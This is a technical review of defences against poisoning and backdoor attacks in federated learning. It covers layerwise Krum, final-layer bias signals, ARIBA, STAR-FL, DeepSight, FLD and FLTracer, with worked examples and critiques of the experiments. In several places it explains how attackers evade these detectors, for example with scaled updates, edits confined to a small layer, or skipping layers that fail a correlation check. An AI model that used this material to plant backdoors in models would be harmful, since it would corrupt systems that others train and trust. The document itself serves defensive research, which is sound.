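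The proof of the second condition splits the output into two parts, F_1 and F_2, and bounds ‖F‖^r by ‖F_1‖^r + ‖F_2‖^r. This is exact for r = 2 but wrong for r = 3 and r = 4. For example, if both parts have length 1, the whole has length √2, so its fourth power is 4, while the bound is 2. The error is harmless because doubling the right-hand side repairs the proof, and the definition allows any constant factor.

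A more serious problem with the claim that layerwise application can give a tighter bound on α is that at least one layer must have a ratio of error to gradient at least as large as the whole model's. This is because the model's squared ratio is a weighted average of the layers' squared ratios. The claim relies on sin α growing with the square root of the dimension, since each layer has fewer dimensions than the model. But each layer also has only part of the gradient, so ‖g‖ shrinks too.

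Suppose a large layer has a gradient of length 100 and an honest error of 5, while a small layer has a gradient of length 1 and an error of 0.1. With 20 clients and 4 attackers, the formula gives an α of about 29 degrees for the whole model and 73 degrees for the small layer alone. The layerwise proof must use the larger angle.

Blanchard and colleagues show that Krum's average output lies within η√d σ of the true gradient. Squared distances and squared errors both add up over layers, so running Krum on each layer separately gives the same total bound as running it on the whole model, and the same 29-degree angle.

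In the example, the bound for whole-model Krum allows a total deviation of about 48, and all of it can fall in the small layer, whose gradient has length 1. Layerwise Krum limits the deviation in that layer to about 0.95. This is an advantage against concentrated edits, but α doesn't reflect it because α is a single angle for the whole model.

All of this assumes that honest updates are independent draws from one distribution centred on the true gradient. Non-IID data violate this assumption. Long local training, such as the ten epochs per round that clients ran in the experiments, also violates it because the resulting update is no longer an unbiased estimate of a gradient.

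*Fixing by Mixing* (2023) uses a definition of robustness that avoids the assumption. For every possible group of n − f clients, it limits the squared distance between the output and the group's average to κ times the group's own mean squared distance from that average. For a slightly adapted Krum, it proves

κ = 6(1 + f / (n − 2f))

which equals 8 for 20 clients and 4 attackers. The same addition over layers works here, so layerwise Krum keeps the same κ, and each layer gets a limit based on how much honest clients disagree in that layer. Where they disagree widely, the limit is correspondingly loose.

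### Where the gains came from

García-Márquez and colleagues tested the scheme on image classification with EMNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing), CIFAR-10 and CelebA-S (celebrity portraits, smiling or not). In the IID versions, 200 clients held equal shares of the data. In the non-IID versions, each EMNIST client held one writer's digits and each of 1,800 CelebA-S clients held one celebrity's portraits. They used the small convolutional network for the digits and clothing, and a pre-trained EfficientNet-B0 for the other two datasets.

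They also tested layerwise application and cosine distance separately. The table gives Krum's test accuracy in percent with no malicious clients, averaged over the last ten rounds.

| Dataset | Plain Krum | Layerwise only | Cosine and clipping only | Layerwise, cosine and clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84.4 | 86.5 | 83.6 | 87.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 85.2 | 87.0 | 87.8 | 87.9 |
| EMNIST, IID | 98.4 | 98.7 | 98.9 | 98.9 |
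| EMNIST, non-IID | 89.9 | 92.3 | 93.6 | 93.5 |
| CelebA-S, IID | 91.3 | 92.0 | 91.2 | 91.7 |
| CelebA-S, non-IID | 72.4 | 71.2 | 87.0 | 88.5 |

The advertised gain of "up to 16%" comes from non-IID CelebA-S, where accuracy rose from 72.4% to 88.5%. This test had no attackers, so it shows that the new rule reduces accuracy less than plain Krum does, but it doesn't measure resistance to attacks. Cosine distance with clipping produced nearly all of the gain on its own. Layerwise application alone did slightly worse than plain Krum, but it added 1.5 points when combined with cosine distance.

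Applying the rules layer by layer helped more on CIFAR-10, where it added 2.1 points alone and 3.5 on top of cosine distance. García-Márquez and colleagues attribute this to EfficientNet-B0, which spreads its parameters over many layers, so each layerwise comparison covers far fewer of them. The small network's extreme imbalance motivated the method, but there layerwise application added up to 2.4 points alone and almost nothing on top of cosine distance.

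The tests can't show how much of the cosine gain is due to clipping, because every cosine version uses clipping and no Euclidean version does.

The experiments used versions of the other two rules that differ from the originals, so their results need to be read with care. The tested GeoMed adds up squared distances, and two colluding clients can defeat that rule. The tested Bulyan averages the five updates with the lowest Krum scores but omits the parameter-by-parameter step meant to stop concentrated changes, so the results don't show whether that step works.

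This simplified Bulyan is better known as MultiKrum. Blanchard and colleagues left its resilience as an open question, and *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) gave the first proof that it is robust. On CIFAR-10 without attackers, cosine distance and clipping raised MultiKrum's accuracy from 82.8% to 94.6%, while layerwise application alone left it at 82.8%. García-Márquez and colleagues suggest that averaging several updates may already balance the layers. If so, layerwise application may help Krum partly by using more than one client's training, which has little to do with attackers.

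### The attack in the tests

The only attack tested was random label flipping, in which malicious clients train on data with some labels replaced at random. This untargeted attack makes their updates nearly random. García-Márquez and colleagues do not state what share of clients was malicious, and they report no results for plain averaging, so it is hard to tell how much the attack would have damaged an undefended model.

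The attack had little effect on plain Krum. Accuracy fell from 84.4% to 83.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 85.2% to 84.9% on Fashion-MNIST, so a better defence had little loss to prevent. On non-IID CelebA-S, layerwise Krum reached 84.1% under attack but only 71.2% without it. The attack presumably didn't cause the higher accuracy, and some of the differences may be due to chance, since the tables give one figure per setting and no measure of spread.

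The experiments offer very little evidence about concentrated edits, because training on random labels disturbs the whole network, and the dense layer alone may be enough to expose the attack. The case for layerwise rules rests on geometry. An edit that stands out from honest updates in its own layer scores poorly there, however ordinary the rest of the update looks. An edit within the honest range can still be selected, and Krum then applies it at full strength because it doesn't average it with other updates.

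### Layers from different clients

Whole-model Krum returns one client's complete update, but layerwise Krum may combine one client's convolutional layers with another's dense layers. The combination may work worse than either client's original update.

Suppose a network has one parameter in each of its two layers and outputs a·b·x for an input x. Both parameters start at 1, and the correct output is 2x. One client reaches this by setting a to 2, and the other by setting b to 2. Taking a from the first client and b from the second gives 4x. The opposite choice gives x, the same output as before training. Plain averaging also mixes the clients, but it sets both parameters to 1.5 and gives 2.25x, which is much closer to 2x.

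The mismatch should grow with longer local training and more varied data. The non-IID CelebA-S results partly fit this expectation. Across three rules, each tested with and without the attack, layerwise application alone reduced accuracy in five of six comparisons. The full method also mixes layers, but it had the best accuracy in five of the six. García-Márquez and colleagues did not measure how often the selected layers came from different clients.

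Mixing layers from different clients also gives attackers more chances to contribute to the model. If a fifth of the clients are malicious and their updates are indistinguishable from honest ones, whole-model Krum will pick a malicious update in about one round in five. With ten layers and independent choices, at least one layer would come from a malicious client in about nine rounds out of ten, though the attackers would usually control only a small part of the model. The true figure is probably lower, because the choices for different layers are unlikely to be independent in real networks.

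On the other hand, combining layers from different clients helps when the clients are corrupted in different places. *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* (2018) proves that no rule that returns a single submitted update, Krum included, can withstand this kind of corruption in general. Suppose a model has five layers, each of ten clients submits one bad layer, and every layer is bad in two of the updates. Krum has no clean update to choose, but layerwise Krum can assemble one from the eight clean copies of each layer.

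## Final-layer biases and convolution kernels

Layerwise Krum checks every layer because it assumes nothing about where an attack will show up. If poisoned training always showed up in the same place, the server could check only that place, with less computation and fewer chances of a false alarm. Several defences are built on this idea, but they differ in where they look. In *Anomaly Localization in Model Gradients Under Backdoor Attacks Against Federated Learning*, Bilgin (2021) found signs of poisoning in the biases of the final layer. In *Identifying Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Anomaly Detection*, Mi, Sun and colleagues (2022) got their clearest results from convolutional layers in the middle of the network.

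### How relabelled images move a class bias

The final layer of a classifier computes a score for each class by multiplying the network's internal features by weights and adding the class's bias. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Training usually minimizes the cross-entropy loss, which is −log of the probability that the model gives to the labelled class. If the model gives class c the probability p_c, the gradient of the loss with respect to that class's bias is

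p_c − 1 if the example's label is c, and p_c otherwise

*Recovering Labels from Local Updates in Federated Learning* (2024) derives this with the chain rule. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so each example raises the bias of its labelled class and lowers all the others. Chen and Vikalo (2023) point out in *Heterogeneity-Guided Client Sampling* that the rise equals all the falls combined. Over a client's whole dataset, one step with learning rate η changes the bias by

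η × (share of examples labelled c − average predicted probability of c)

In Bilgin's experiments, malicious clients labelled images of striped cars as birds. Suppose a model with three classes gives the true class of any image a probability of 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each. An honest client has ten images of each class. A malicious client has the same 30 images plus 15 striped cars labelled "bird", so a third of its data is poisoned. The table shows the total push on each bias.

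| Images | Number | Car bias | Bird bias | Dog bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars labelled "car" | 10 | +2 | −1 | −1 |
| Birds labelled "bird" | 10 | −1 | +2 | −1 |
| Dogs labelled "dog" | 10 | −1 | −1 | +2 |
| Honest client's total | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Striped cars labelled "bird" | 15 | −12 | +13.5 | −1.5 |
| Malicious client's total | 45 | −12 | +13.5 | −1.5 |

The honest client's errors cancel, but the striped cars all push the final-layer biases in the same direction, and nothing in the honest data offsets them. Averaged over the malicious client's 45 images, the push is −0.27 for "car", +0.30 for "bird" and −0.03 for "dog".

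Weights in the final layer receive the same errors, but each error is first multiplied by the strength of a feature, which varies from image to image. Bilgin's theoretical argument relies on this difference. It covers a network with a single output ŷ, a sigmoid function g that squeezes the output into the range from 0 to 1, and a squared-error loss. For a target y, the gradients are

bias: (ŷ − y) g′(a)

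weight: (ŷ − y) g′(a) o

where a is the score before the sigmoid, g′ is the slope of the sigmoid and o is the feature. Gradients in earlier layers involve further weights and slopes. Mislabelled data produce large errors ŷ − y, so Bilgin expects the clearest anomalies in the final bias, where the fewest other factors interfere.

The argument is weaker for squared error, because the slope of a sigmoid is nearly zero when the network is confidently wrong. If the output is 0.01 and the poisoned label is 1, the squared-error gradient is only about −0.01. Cross-entropy gives −0.99, so the argument is stronger for the loss that most classifiers use. Having fewer factors doesn't guarantee a larger gradient either, since a feature above 1 makes the weight's gradient larger than the bias's.

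### When the biases stand out

Bilgin tested the prediction on CIFAR-10 with ten clients and non-IID data. The network had two convolutional layers, a dense layer of 128 neurons and a final layer of ten. Before the first round, the server trained the network for two epochs on its own data. Each client then trained for two epochs per round, and Bilgin recorded how far each client's parameters moved from the global model.

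With one malicious client and a third of its data poisoned, only the final-layer biases showed an abnormal deviation. Bilgin then varied the number of malicious clients, the learning rate and the share of poisoned data. The total amount of poisoned data stayed the same in the runs with two and five malicious clients, which implies that about 1/15 of each malicious client's data was poisoned in the five-client run.

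| Malicious clients | Learning rate | Poisoned share of their data | Their final-layer biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 1/3 | Stand out until about round 7 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 1/6 | Stand out until about round 5 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 1/15 | Do not stand out |
| 1 | 0.1 | 1/3 | Spike in most rounds |
| 1 | 0.001 | 1/3 | Stand out, on a smaller scale |
| 1 | 0.01 | All | Stand out in every round |
| 1 | 0.01 | 1/10 | Stand out until about round 6 |
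| 1 | 0.01 | 1/50 | Deviate much less |

At a learning rate of 0.01, biases stood out most clearly when the attack was failing. A single attacker with only poisoned data had biases that stood out in every round, but it could not plant the backdoor. Five attackers did plant it, and the global model did better on the backdoor than on its main task, but the attackers' biases looked normal in every round.

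The result with five attackers likely arose because each had less poisoned data and the global model quickly learned the backdoor. Once the model classifies striped cars as birds, the poisoned labels produce little error and hardly change the biases. Bilgin similarly concludes that anomalies appear while attackers insert a backdoor and disappear while they maintain it, so the server needs to catch them early. Bilgin attributes the five-attacker result to the attackers no longer being a minority, but that can't be the whole explanation, because five of the ten curves could still run well above the others.

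The run with a learning rate of 0.1 is an exception. Its single attacker succeeded, and the attacker's biases kept spiking because honest clients partly erased the backdoor between rounds and the attacker restored it. The scale of the deviation also changed with the learning rate, so a threshold set for one learning rate would not work for another.

Bilgin studied which parts of a model to check for anomalies but did not test a detector, and reports no true-positive or false-positive rates. The evidence comes from one backdoor on one small network.

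### ARIBA and the kernels of one layer

Mi and colleagues turned the search for a local trace into a working defence, ARIBA. It examines a single convolutional layer, by default one in the middle of the network. Such a layer consists of kernels, small grids of weights that each respond to a local pattern such as an edge. ARIBA works in four steps:

1. The server computes each client's update and subtracts the average update of all the clients. What remains is the client's deviation from the average.
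2. It cuts the deviation in the chosen layer into kernels. With n clients and m kernels per client, this gives nm short vectors.
3. It computes the Mahalanobis distance of each kernel M from the mean M̄ of all nm kernels:

   d = √((M − M̄)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (M − M̄))

   where Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the kernels' entries vary and how they vary together.
4. It estimates the number of malicious clients, k̃, and marks the k̃m kernels with the largest distances as outliers. It then removes the k̃ clients with the most marks and averages the rest.

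Mahalanobis distance measures a deviation relative to the usual spread in its direction. Suppose kernels had two independent weights, with standard deviations of 10 and 1. Deviations of (10, 0) and (0, 10) have the same Euclidean length, but their Mahalanobis distances are 1 and 10 because the second weight rarely moves that far. ARIBA pools all kernels from all clients in one calculation, which would make little sense if some kernels routinely moved more than others in the same direction. Subtracting the average update beforehand removes the movement that clients share.

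In the main tests, 5 of 50 clients were malicious and the server set k̃ to 10. The attackers waited until the global model had nearly converged, then multiplied their updates by 10. Mi and colleagues tried three kinds of backdoor and measured success on 30 images for each. The counts below are converted from the shares they report.

| Backdoor | Images misclassified without a defence | With ARIBA | Test accuracy without a defence | With ARIBA |
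|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen images | 27 of 30 | 4 of 30 | 88.9% | 90.0% |
| Pixel pattern | 25 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 98.9% | 99.2% |
| Natural feature, such as a green car | 20 of 30 | 7 of 30 | 71.3% | 72.9% |

ARIBA removed all five attackers in each case. Some of the remaining errors are probably ordinary mistakes, since even a clean model misclassifies some images. ARIBA also removed five of the 45 honest clients, because it always drops exactly k̃ clients, even in rounds without an attack. If the server sets k̃ too low, ARIBA fails to remove some attackers.

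Mi and colleagues also report a "confidence" of 0.79 to 0.95 for these decisions. Their formula gives at most 0.5 with 5 attackers and k̃ = 10, so they presumably calculated something else, perhaps the share of the attackers' kernels that ARIBA marked.

These attacks were easy to detect in one respect, because multiplying an update by 10 enlarges it in every layer at a time when honest updates have become small. Mi and colleagues acknowledge that a check on the whole-model norm also catches the basic attack, so they tested attackers that trained to keep their updates small. ARIBA still removed all of them. It missed some attackers when they scaled their updates much less, but the backdoor then had little effect.

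Mi and colleagues found that ARIBA remained effective on other convolutional layers, with the highest confidence in the middle layers, but they leave the reason open. This result doesn't necessarily contradict Bilgin's. Bilgin's attackers didn't scale their updates, and Bilgin looked at the largest change in a parameter, whereas ARIBA uses the pattern across whole kernels.

ARIBA can also miss a concentrated edit within the layer it examines. If that layer has 100 kernels and there are 50 clients, with k̃ = 10, the server marks 1,000 of 5,000 kernels, or 20 per client on average. Changing one kernel adds at most one mark, however large the change is. Counting kernels works against an attack that disturbs much of the layer, but the count does not reflect the size of a concentrated edit.

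### STAR-FL and the return to the final layer

Both of these studies are now mainly of historical interest, but detectors still examine the final layer. Nguyen, Wong and colleagues (2023) compare clients' final-layer gradients in *FedGrad*, and *FedBlock* (2024) justifies such comparisons on the grounds that attackers who share an objective should produce similar changes in that layer. *Secure-CHG* (2026) argues that an attack's signature is strongest there and weakens in earlier layers.

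The first filter in *STAR-FL* (Tabassum and Wu, 2026) examines each client's final-layer update. It uses principal component analysis (PCA) to reduce each update to two numbers, its coordinates along the two directions in which the updates vary most. K-means clustering then splits the clients into two groups, and the server treats the group with the higher average cosine similarity between members as suspicious. Attackers all learn the same backdoor, so their updates should be more alike than those of honest clients, who learn from varied data. The server also flags clients that lie far from the centre of their group.

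A second filter compares each client's whole update with a running average of its past updates, to catch attackers who are active only in some rounds. Tabassum and Wu write that the server removes clients that both filters flag, but their algorithm is much stricter and removes clients that either filter flags.

The last stage deals with attackers who pass the filters. For each parameter, the server adds up the signs of the remaining updates. If the total is small (the cutoff is 3 or 4), the server reverses the averaged change to that parameter.

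Tabassum and Wu give two reasons for using the final layer. It is small, so analyzing it takes little computation, and in targeted attacks the adversary mainly manipulates this layer to link the trigger to the target label, leaving earlier layers close to normal. They cite earlier work for the second reason and don't compare layers in their own tests.

The experiments had 20 clients, with ten drawn per round. The table shows results with 30% malicious clients, and each cell gives main-task accuracy followed by attack success rate. RLR is an earlier defence based on the same kind of sign count, and FoolsGold gives less weight to clients whose updates are very similar.

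| Defence | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 92.3% / 100% | 78.1% / 77.5% | 59.3% / 52.0% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 91.3% / 77.4% | 72.4% / 66.0% | 42.8% / 34.0% |
| RLR | 91.0% / 48.6% | 74.7% / 43.6% | 51.7% / 21.0% |
| FoolsGold | 91.9% / 39.5% | 75.0% / 71.3% | 57.8% / 43.0% |
| STAR-FL | 90.0% / 3.6% | 72.6% / 4.1% | 53.6% / 7.0% |

STAR-FL stopped the backdoors far better than the alternatives, but its accuracy was two to six percentage points lower than that of plain averaging. It also held attack success to 3.4% on Fashion-MNIST and 4.3% on CIFAR-10 when attackers added noise to their updates, attacked in every round and used several triggers.

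It is unclear how much of this is due to the final layer. With 10% malicious clients on CIFAR-10, the final-layer filter alone held attack success to 4.6%, and the filter based on past behaviour held it to 6.5%. The sign rule without either filter held it to 4.7%, apparently with the same share of attackers. Tabassum and Wu give no result for plain averaging at 10%, so we can't tell how well the attack would have worked without a defence.

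The 10% setting is also an odd test of a filter that detects attackers by their similarity to each other. Only two of the 20 clients are malicious, and random sampling should put both in the same round about a quarter of the time. The other rounds have at most one attacker, so there is no second attacker for it to resemble.

At 30%, the filters probably matter more, since RLR's sign counting alone leaves attack success above 40% on both Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. But the tests at 30% don't separate the effect of the final-layer filter from that of the filter based on past updates.

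### Outside the watched layer

A detector that examines only one layer gives the same score to any two updates that match in that layer. In the digit network of McMahan and colleagues, a final-layer detector would ignore 99.7% of the parameters. ARIBA, conversely, would miss an edit to only the ten output biases, even one that shifts the model's predictions on every image.

The assumption that backdoors concentrate in the final layer therefore depends on how attackers train, and it can fail badly. Abacha, Teo and colleagues (2026) found in *FedSurrogate* that against Neurotoxin, a stealthier attack, FedGrad flagged 1% of malicious clients and at least 98% of honest ones on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. FedGrad caught every attacker using more conventional backdoors on those datasets, but it also flagged 43% to 72% of honest clients.

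*Detecting and Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in OTA-FL Systems* (2026) checks suspicious clients in every layer and accepts those that pass in enough layers, so it doesn't have to guess which layers an attack will affect. FLD and FLTracer, covered in the next section, also score all layers.

### Honest clients with unusual labels

Final-layer biases have a further weakness as a signal, because honest training moves them too. Chen and Vikalo use them for a different purpose, to estimate how balanced a client's data are, so that the server can favour clients with a good mix of classes. They derive the expected change in the bias of class c:

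ηR (D_c ΣE − E_c)

R is the number of local epochs, and D_c is the share of the client's examples that have label c. E_c is the average probability the model wrongly gives to class c on examples of other classes, and ΣE is the sum of these values over all classes. The bias for class c rises more when D_c is larger. An honest client with many bird examples therefore raises the bird bias, as does an attacker who relabels cars as birds.

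The table uses the three-class example to show how serious the overlap is. It compares the average push from the malicious client's 45 images with the average push from honest clients, both for an untrained model that gives every class a probability of one third and for the partly trained model used earlier.

| Model | Client | Car bias | Bird bias | Dog bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | Malicious | −0.11 | +0.22 | −0.11 |
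| Untrained | Honest, with 10 cars, 25 birds and 10 dogs | −0.11 | +0.22 | −0.11 |
| Partly trained | Malicious | −0.27 | +0.30 | −0.03 |
| Partly trained | Honest, with 10 cars, 25 birds and 10 dogs | −0.03 | +0.07 | −0.03 |
| Partly trained | Honest, with only birds | −0.10 | +0.20 | −0.10 |

With the untrained model, the bias gradient depends only on the label counts, so the malicious client and an honest client with the same labels make the same first step, and no threshold on the biases can separate them. Their updates diverge as the model improves, because the honest client's errors shrink while the false labels still contradict the model's predictions. Even then, the bird-only client moves the bird bias two-thirds as far as the attacker does. The car bias separates these two clients better, so the pattern over all classes is more informative than the largest single change, which Bilgin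 plotted.

A final-layer detector should therefore work best after the model has learned its main task and before it has learned the backdoor. The formula assumes ordinary gradient descent. Chen and Vikalo note that updates are no longer proportional to gradients with optimizers such as Adam, which rescale each parameter's step. In their experiments, they could still tell balanced clients from unbalanced ones with these optimizers.

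STAR-FL also performs worse when clients have different labels. Tabassum and Wu divided the data with a Dirichlet distribution, in which a lower α spreads each class less evenly over the clients. For these tests, they let the server choose the number of clusters and dropped the step that removes clients far from their cluster's centre, to avoid excluding honest clients. With 30% malicious clients, accuracy and attack success were as follows.

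| Data | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| IID | 90.0% / 3.6% | 72.6% / 4.1% |
| α = 1.0 | 88.2% / 9.1% | 56.3% / 10.6% |
| α = 0.5 | 79.2% / 20.1% | 42.7% / 13.0% |

Some of the lost accuracy is due to the uneven data rather than the defence, but it is impossible to tell how much without figures for plain averaging on the same splits. The uneven data is a weaker excuse for the rise in attack success on Fashion-MNIST, from 3.6% to 20.1%.

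Rieger, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) designed *DeepSight* to avoid rejecting honest clients with unusual data. For each neuron in the final layer, DeepSight adds up the absolute changes to its bias and incoming weights, squares the total and divides by the sum of these squares over all neurons in the layer. The resulting values roughly indicate how often each label occurs in the client's data. DeepSight then counts how many neurons exceed a small fraction of the client's largest value. Backdoor training tends to focus on few labels, so the server marks a client as suspicious if its count is no more than half the median across clients.

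DeepSight groups clients that seem to have similar training data, based on these neuron values, the cosine between their final-layer bias updates, and their models' outputs on random inputs. It rejects a group only if a large enough share of its members are marked as suspicious, so an honest client marked by mistake can still be accepted if its group contains enough unmarked clients. An honest client whose data resemble nobody else's may end up in a group of one and be rejected if it is marked.

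## FLD and FLTracer: a score for every layer

A server that doesn't know which layers an attack will target can score every layer and then combine the scores into a decision about the client. Two early systems applied this idea in a general form. *Mitigating Backdoors in Federated Learning with FLD* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2023) compares each layer with the other clients' copies of it and decides by a vote across layers. *FLTracer* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) extracts several kinds of evidence from each update and acts if any one looks abnormal.

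### How FLD scores a layer

FLD (Federated Layer Detection) gives each client a connectivity-based outlier factor (COF) for every layer. The server starts from one client's copy of the layer and links it to its nearest neighbours in a chain, always adding the closest one that remains. It then averages the link lengths, giving earlier links more weight, and divides the result by the average of the same quantity for the neighbours. A client that is about as well connected as its neighbours scores close to 1.

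Suppose a layer has one parameter, and six clients send the values 1, 2.2, 3, 4.1, 5 and 12. With two neighbours per chain, the first five clients score between 0.95 and 1.16, and the sixth scores 5.1. The server computes the median of these scores (1.04) and their median absolute deviation, or MAD (0.09), and flags any client at least three MADs from the median in either direction. The normal range is about 0.77 to 1.30, so the server flags only the sixth client.

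Because COF is a ratio, dividing all six values by 1,000 would not change the scores. A layer whose weights hardly change is therefore checked as strictly as one whose weights change a lot.

Lin and colleagues reject some other outlier methods for requiring the number of neighbours in advance, but COF requires it too. If four colluding clients send nearly identical layers and COF uses only two neighbours, each attacker's neighbours are other attackers, so it scores about 1, which is normal.

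### A majority of layers

FLD excludes a client from the round if it flags at least half of that client's layers, and averages the remaining models with equal weights. This rule works against an attack that disturbs most of the network a little, but works badly against a concentrated edit. ResNet-18, a common image network, has 62 blocks of trainable parameters if weights and biases count separately, so an attacker could distort 30 of them by any amount and stay in the average.

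Lin and colleagues present a proof that, under FLD, the global model's expected error approaches its minimum at a rate of 1/√t after t training rounds. The proof treats the clients that FLD keeps as honest, so it doesn't show how often the scores catch an attacker. It also assumes that the training loss is strongly convex, shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, which isn't true of neural networks.

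The last step of the proof looks wrong even under those assumptions. Let Z_t be the average squared distance between the global model and the best one. The proof arrives at

Z_{t+1} ≤ (1 − η_t μ) Z_t + η_t A

where η_t is the learning rate and μ and A are positive constants. Each round removes a fraction η_t μ of the distance and adds η_t A. These balance when Z_t reaches A/μ, so the bound levels off there instead of falling to zero.

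A version of FLD scores each layer of encrypted updates. The server adds the same random numbers to every client's encrypted parameters, and a second server decrypts the results and computes the scores. The random numbers cancel in the distance between any two clients, so the COF scores don't change. Neither server sees the original updates, provided the two don't collude, but the second server can subtract one client's masked parameters from another's and learn exactly how they differ.

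### FLD in experiments

The table shows results on CIFAR-10 with ten clients per round. In the constrain-and-scale attack, two malicious clients train their models to resemble honest ones over several rounds. In the distributed backdoor attack (DBA), four malicious clients each plant part of the trigger. Each cell gives main-task accuracy followed by attack success rate.

| Defence | Constrain-and-scale | DBA |
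|---|---|---|
| None | 88.0% / 96.7% | 85.6% / 97.3% |
| Krum | 56.8% / 13.9% | 54.1% / 0.0% |
| Bulyan | 88.6% / 91.4% | 86.9% / 95.8% |
| FLAME | 88.9% / 7.0% | 85.4% / 12.3% |
| FLD | 89.0% / 0.0% | 86.4% / 0.6% |

FLD also held the success rate of constrain-and-scale to 0% on handwritten digits, Tiny-ImageNet (photographs in 200 classes) and next-word prediction with Reddit posts. FLAME did too, so FLD was clearly better only on CIFAR-10. FLD was weakest against an attack that uses rare inputs, reducing its success rate from 76.0% to 7.1%. Clipping is also less effective against this kind of attack.

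These comparisons can't show how much scoring each layer separately contributes, because the defences differ in many other ways. Lin and colleagues isolated that effect by applying the same COF score and MAD threshold to all the weights joined into one vector, then varying how much of the attackers' data was poisoned. As poisoning increased, attack success against whole-model scoring rose and then fell, so it was weakest against moderate poisoning, while FLD remained effective. Their explanation is that heavier poisoning plants the backdoor faster but also makes the update easier to detect.

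That is decent evidence for scoring layers separately, though it comes from one dataset. They report no true-positive or false-positive rates, and none of the attacks they tested was designed to stay within a small layer.

### What a joined vector hides

Zhang and colleagues give two reasons why a detector applied to the whole update vector misses attacks. Update values are larger in shallow layers, near the input, than in deep ones, so the vector barely reflects an anomaly in a deep layer. If an attacker changes only selected parts of the model, the normal values in the rest also mask the change.

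The second reason is the dilution that the norm-share formula describes. The first reason makes the dilution worse, because a layer's share of the squared norm depends on the size of its values as well as their number. If a small layer's values are a tenth as large as those in other layers, its share is about a hundredth of what it would be if all layers had values of the same size.

FLTracer therefore takes four features from each update and examines them separately.

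| Feature | What the server compares | Attacks it should reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Signs | The direction of every parameter's change | Reversed updates |
| Ranks | The client's position among all clients for every parameter | Added noise, scaled-up updates, and updates designed to pass robust averaging |
| Classifier | The weights and biases of the final layer | Relabelled training data |
| Feature extractor | Scores for the layers before the classifier | Most backdoors |

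The ranks don't depend on how far apart the clients' values are. If ten clients send values for one parameter, the smallest gets rank 1 and the largest gets rank 10, whether they differ by 0.001 or by 100. A parameter in a deep layer with small values therefore counts as much as one in a shallow layer with large values.

Ranking corrects for the scale of a layer's values but not for the number of parameters in the layer. In the digit network of McMahan and colleagues, the ten output biases supply only ten of 1.66 million ranks, so they again contribute almost nothing. Ranks are also capped, so a value a thousand times too large gets the same rank of 10 as one that is only just the largest.

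For the signs, the ranks and the classifier, the server uses PCA to reduce each client's feature to one number. It then divides that number's distance from the median by 1.4826 times the MAD and flags scores above 2.5. In a normal distribution, 99.38% of values lie below the point 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. Zhang and colleagues misread this figure as the probability that a flagged client is malicious. Their score ignores the sign of the deviation, so about 1.2% of honest clients would exceed the threshold on one test. If one client in ten is malicious and the test flags every malicious client, about 90% of flagged clients are malicious.

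### Kernels, blocks and a client's own history

In a convolutional network, FLTracer compares each kernel with the same kernel in the other clients' updates. It uses PCA to reduce each kernel to two numbers, then computes its Mahalanobis distance from the centre. Because FLTracer matches kernels by position, kernels that routinely change a lot don't distort the comparison, as they can in ARIBA. This produces a map of anomaly scores for every convolutional layer.

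The server takes the median map over clients and computes its correlation with each client's map, one layer at a time. It flags a client outright if the correlation in any layer is close to −1. A client becomes a suspect if the correlation is negative in every layer or falls with depth, because Zhang and colleagues found that backdoors leave more anomalies in deep layers.

Honest clients with unusual data can show the same pattern, so FLTracer next compares each suspect with its own past. It uses a Kalman filter, which predicts a system's next state from earlier observations, to predict how far each layer's scores should have moved from the client's usual pattern. A large unexpected change confirms the suspicion. The method tolerates gradual changes in data, such as a car's camera recording by day and then at dusk, but not abrupt ones, even from honest clients. It also needs three rounds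 of updates from each client before it can make predictions, which takes about 30 rounds for a typical client if the server draws 10 of 100 clients per round.

The history check averages the change over all kernels in a layer. The largest layers of a standard ResNet-18 have 262,144 kernels each, so a change to a few of them would hardly affect the average.

Transformers, the networks behind current language models and many image models, have no convolution kernels in their main blocks, so FLTracer gives each block a single PCA-based score and runs the same two checks. A block contains attention weights, other large matrices and a few very small components, and an edit to a small component can change the block's score too little to be detected.

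The server can also use the features to trace an attack. The flag identifies the client and the round, the feature that raised it suggests the type of attack, and the scores for individual layers point to the affected part of the model. The feature correctly indicated the type for 95% of relabelling attacks, 84% of sign reversals, 80% of backdoors and 78% of attacks designed to pass robust averaging.

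### Detection rates and rival results

Zhang and colleagues tested FLTracer with non-IID data on image, driving and motion-sensor tasks. The table gives average true-positive and false-positive rates. DnC is an earlier defence that looks for outliers along the direction in which updates vary most.

| Defence | Untargeted attacks | Backdoors |
|---|---|---|
| MultiKrum | 31.8% / 32.5% | 83.2% / 25.4% |
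| FLAME | Not tested | 47.7% / 29.3% |
| DnC | 74.2% / 22.7% | 85.9% / 18.3% |
| FLTracer | 95.2% / 3.0% | 99.1% / 2.3% |

The tested version of MultiKrum drops two more clients than there are attackers, so some of its false positives are unavoidable. With one attacker among ten clients, it must exclude at least two of the nine honest ones, or 22%. FLTracer's false positive rate rose to 7.7% on CIFAR-10 when every client held images of only one class.

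The backdoor tests favor the history check because the attackers behaved normally until the model had converged. When an attacker started in the first round, the server had to treat suspects as malicious without the history check, and the attack success rate was 14%.

Two tests with attackers who knew the defence are relevant to concentrated edits. A backdoor confined to the biases and the classifier succeeded only 9.5% of the time, apparently because they have too few parameters to encode it. An attacker who left out the layers that would fail the correlation check reached a 27.1% success rate after 100 rounds. Both tests used backdoors on one network, and edits to a small layer can do other kinds of damage.

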